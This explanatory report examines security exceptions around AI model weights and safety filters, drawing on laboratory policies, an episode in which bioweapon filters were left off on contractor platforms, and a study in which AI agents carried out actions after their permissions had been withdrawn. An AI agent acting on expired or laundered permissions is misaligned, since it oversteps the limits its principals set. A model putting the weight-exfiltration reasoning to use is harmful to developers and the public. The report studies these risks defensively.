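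The risk of banning exceptions depends largely on how easily someone can find the workarounds. Anyone can inspect a public website's certificate, so an authority would struggle to hide a late revocation. A security office can also scan for open ports. It is much less likely to notice that two colleagues share a password, so banning exceptions to a password rule could easily backfire.

People are also less likely to cheat if they have an acceptable alternative. A pilot with a broken landing light has little reason to conceal it if the equipment list permits a daytime flight. A researcher who must wait a month for an answer has much more reason to copy the files to a personal laptop. The objection is therefore a good argument for deciding quickly and for looking for workarounds before and after a limit takes effect. It is a weaker argument for letting approved exceptions run indefinitely, because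 the company can refuse to renew those it no longer needs without giving anyone a reason to cheat.

### How the measures compare

The ranking below concerns the strength of the evidence that each measure makes exceptions end.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic expiry | Randomized experiment with Chrome users | Individual users, not organizations |
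| 2 | Approval from outside the project | Fall in expired certifications in the Navy's surface fleet | The Navy added training and staff at the same time |
| 3 | Public decisions and refusal | Browser makers' public records | Individual cases, with no rate of delays before and after |
| 4 | Changing the rule or the tool | Removes the need for an exception by definition | Doesn't show that the new rule is as safe |
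| 5 | Fixed repair periods | Detailed FAA rules | No figures on results |

The gap between first and second place is the clearest, because only the Chrome study randomly assigned people to different policies. The order of the other four is debatable. Fixed repair periods may well deserve a higher place, since grounding an aircraft when the repair period ends is a form of automatic expiry. NASA's purge shows that an organization can also remove thousands of obsolete waivers by paying people to review them all, though this doesn't fit any of the five measures.

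## Exceptions for researchers and access to AI model weights

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so AI laboratories restrict access to them. Many researchers need only the model's answers, but those studying how it works internally have to read its calculations, and fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) changes the weights. An engineer investigating why a model behaves differently on two types of chip may have to load the weights on both.

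A laboratory can build tools that let researchers do much of this work without giving them the weights. But a tool supports only the experiments its builders expected, and a team with a release date or a conference deadline may not have time to wait for a new tool. The team then has the same reason to ask for an exception as the launch team had for its firewall port.

### Why a stolen copy is different

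Closing a port ends the exposure, but withdrawing someone's access to weights doesn't help if that person, or an intruder using their account, has already copied them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief could run a stolen model on outside computers, beyond its developer's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic couldn't recall a stolen copy of one of its Claude models or switch it off.

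A short time limit on an exception gives a thief fewer chances to steal model weights, but it can't undo a theft. The conditions in place when an exception begins therefore matter more for weights than for most ordinary IT.

The size of the weights gives some protection. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, although it called these limits preliminary in 2025. A thief could copy out a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. A copy on a researcher's own machine removes this protection, because a thief can take the drive.

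### A university's self-service firewall

The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has long given researchers exceptions quickly. When researchers wanted to connect to their machines from off campus, the IT department used to handle each request by hand, which was slow and made exceptions hard to audit or to end on time.

*The SFS Summer Research Study at UMBC* (Sherman, Golaszewski and colleagues, 2018) describes NetAdmin, a web tool the university launched in 2006. Faculty and staff could use it to open the firewall immediately for common services on machines they controlled. Less common requests still went to the IT department. Each opening expired after a year, even if it was still in use, but its owner could renew it without anyone else's approval.

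Exceptions typically covered fewer than 200 machines, on a network with more than 15,000 devices connecting each day. The yearly expiry may have kept the number down, or few researchers may have needed outside access. Sherman and colleagues give no renewal rate and no count from before the tool, so the low number is weak evidence that the expiry worked.

The IT department thought the tool added little risk, since researchers could already do what they liked with their own machines. The tool ran for more than a decade with no known break-in, and state auditors were satisfied with the process. Nobody tested the tool's own security until 2017, when ten students spent four days testing it, using its source code and a virtual copy of the network.

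The students found several likely weaknesses on the first day. The tool ran on an outdated operating system, partly because staff feared an update would break it. More seriously, the credential it used to change the firewall worked for the whole campus, although researchers needed changes only to their own part of the network. The students extracted that credential from the test copy. An attacker who did the same on the real network could have exposed any machine on campus to the internet.

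The exceptions did expire, so the auditors weren't necessarily wrong about the process, but the tool that granted them was a bigger risk than any single exception. A laboratory that automates temporary access to weights should expect a similar problem, because an attacker who takes over the approval system may reach every model it covers. The students recommended a narrower credential and a separate firewall for the research network. A laboratory could similarly give each model its own approval system.

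### Who can reach the weights at Anthropic

At Anthropic, ordinary access to weights already resembles a temporary exception. In May 2025 the company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then ends automatically.

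Anthropic's online log of policy changes (2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights and to give researchers easy-to-use tools that work without direct access. In a 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says that technical controls stop staff from saving weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, and that people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

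A researcher who follows these steps doesn't need an exception, however sensitive the work, but one who wants permanent access or a copy outside the approved storage does. Anthropic's 2025 report and its current policy don't name anyone who can grant such an exception. They also don't require the second person who approves ordinary access to come from another team, so the approver might be a colleague with the same deadline. That would be a much weaker check than the separate authority in the submarine program.

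Anthropic acknowledges that exceptions exist. The planned improvements in its 2025 report include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better figures on whether staff resolve exceptions on time. The report doesn't specify how many exceptions there were, how long they had lasted, or whether any involved weights. The term "bypasses" may also cover departures from the controls that nobody approved.

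For these protections, Anthropic drew partly on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It also defined five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Laboratories still use these levels to assess their security, but the levels don't measure how many exceptions a laboratory has granted, because they describe only which attackers it should be able to stop.

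### Narrowing the rule

A laboratory can also permit something by narrowing its rule. On 14 May 2025, the month it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic changed which employees the security standard had to guard against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

This is a large change because "sophisticated" covers any insider, regardless of skill, who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard's claimed protection therefore excludes theft by almost any researcher who might hold a weight-access exception. The two-person approval still applies to these researchers.

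The change altered the standard for everyone and had no end date, so it was not an exception. It would never appear in an exception register, and nobody has to renew it. But Anthropic published and explained it, so outsiders learned more about it than they usually learn about an exception.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes that explanation in its list of changes. The main threat behind ASL-3 was that many people might get help with biological or chemical weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model didn't change the risk much. The argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model or sells it once, but it is weaker if the thief posts the weights online, because a single theft would then give everyone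 an unguarded model.

### An internal exemption that reached contractors

The best-documented exemption at an AI laboratory involved safety filters rather than model weights. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons and has a setting, meant only for internal use, that turns them off. From May 2025 to April 2026, that setting also applied to the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

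The setting also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the unfiltered conversations. The exemption was reasonable for vetted employees, but it had spread to people whom outside vendors had vetted, often poorly.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

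Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, to prevent similar mistakes, the company is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. It had also extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters, so a laboratory can't rely on monitoring alone to find a forgotten exemption.

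### What laboratories and laws disclose

Anthropic disclosed the contractor problem in one of the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months. The version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 is unusually direct about disclosing temporary exceptions. It requires these reports to cover noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's protections departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily.

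The promise has two large gaps. Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, so a ten-day copy of the weights might not qualify. It also can't report problems it doesn't know about. The contractor problem was still going on when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, but the report didn't consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

The policy also treats temporary changes more leniently. Anthropic says it should try hard to ensure that "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes don't significantly increase the risk. The policy sets no time limit after which a temporary change counts as ongoing, so a team could keep getting the more lenient treatment by repeatedly renewing an exception.

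About once a year, Anthropic commissions an independent review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, and any of them might notice if it left out an exception.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind tied its recommendations to RAND's levels. Neither document gives exception figures, and no major laboratory appears to publish how many weight-access exceptions it grants, how long they last or how many it renews. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures, so the lack of similar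 stories about other laboratories is not evidence that they have fewer exceptions.

State laws probably won't fill the gap soon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes and transfers. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Copies made under an approved exception are authorized, so a developer could grant hundreds of exceptions without having an incident to report. The law does prohibit materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework. That could discourage secret exceptions, or it could lead companies to write frameworks vague enough to allow them.

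New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but also focuses on published frameworks and incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could find exceptions that never caused an incident if they ask for the exception register and test some entries, as TIGTA did at the IRS, but they would probably miss them if they only compare the framework with the company's written procedures.

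### AI agents that remember expired permissions

Researchers increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that works for weeks can't keep rereading everything it has received, so it relies on a stored summary. If the summary omits when a permission expires, the agent may keep using the permission after that date.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested this in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, using invented records from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. In each test, one AI model read a series of messages that granted, changed or withdrew permissions, then wrote a memory. A second model then received a request and had only that memory to rely on.

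In one case, a manager let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier, then restricted the permission to lunches. A later entry in the company's purchasing software listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry could not validly change the permission, but the first model copied it into the memory, which then appeared to allow an order the manager had ruled out.

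When the first model read all the messages at once and wrote structured records, the second carried out 0.8% of the unauthorized requests on average. When the first model instead updated the records after each batch of messages, as a long-running agent would, the second carried out 27.7%. Cerruti and colleagues had picked models for the second role that made no mistakes when the memory was correct, but these models acted on wrongly recorded permissions 99% of the time.

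Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third batch reduced unauthorized actions to 4.3%, but the improvement could disappear quickly. In a smaller purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

These cases were designed to be difficult, and none involved model weights, so the percentages don't predict how often a laboratory's agents would misuse an expired approval. But they are good evidence that an agent's memory is the wrong place to keep an end date. If the server that holds the weights checks the current approval at every request, it will deny access to an agent with an outdated memory. A local copy of the weights has no such check unless the laboratory adds one.

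### A local copy for ten days

Suppose five researchers want a copy of an unreleased model's weights on a workstation in their own lab for ten days. The model sometimes produces garbled output, the release is two weeks away, and the researchers think they can find the fault faster on a machine they control. The security office should first ask what the team needs to do that it can't do with less access.

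| Option | What the team can do | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | Run tests and record chosen internal measurements | Protected servers |
| Smaller or older model | Anything, if the fault also appears there | Workstation, but a less valuable model |
| Timed session on the protected servers | Inspect and change the full model | Protected servers |
| Isolated machine managed by security staff | Inspect the full model and the hardware | A new copy inside the perimeter |
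| Local copy | Everything, with no one else involved | A new copy outside the perimeter |

A timed session would probably be enough to investigate most faults in the model itself. The isolated machine makes sense if the fault seems to come from a particular type of chip. The local copy mainly adds convenience, and it is the only option that puts the full model beyond the limits on outgoing data.

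If the laboratory still wants to allow the exception, the head of security should approve it together with an executive who isn't responsible for the release. The workstation should have no network connection except to a server that supplies the key for its encrypted drive. The model should be used only in a locked room with two named researchers present, and the drive should stay in that room. The request should also record why each narrower option failed, so that a later reviewer can check whether those reasons still apply.

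On day ten, the server stops supplying the key, so the copy becomes unreadable once the machine shuts down, even if everyone has forgotten the exception. The server can force that shutdown at the deadline. Security staff then wipe the drive, check the access logs, cancel any credentials the team gave to AI agents and close the entry in the register. These steps would not recover another copy that someone had made on day three.

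If the team hasn't found the fault, it has to file a new request. The reviewer should compare the full twenty days with the original ten and ask again about the isolated machine. Comparing each extension only with the previous one would risk the normalization of deviance that NASA experienced.

The argument for the exception is that the delay is expensive and the fault may matter for safety. If the local copy saved each of the five researchers ten working days, at $2,000 a day, it would be worth $100,000. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage, that saving exceeds the expected loss only if the exception adds less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of theft. No laboratory could show that from experience, because it would take about 30,000 such exceptions without a theft to bring the 95% upper bound on the added risk that low.

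The laboratory set the release date and can move it, but it can't get leaked weights back. A delayed release could be a much bigger loss than the researchers' time, which would raise the acceptable risk, but a safety fault is a reason to postpone the release rather than loosen the security around the model. The security office should therefore refuse the local copy and offer a timed session the same day. If the fault appears only on the team's own workstation, security staff can move that machine inside the perimeter for the ten days and wipe it before returning it.
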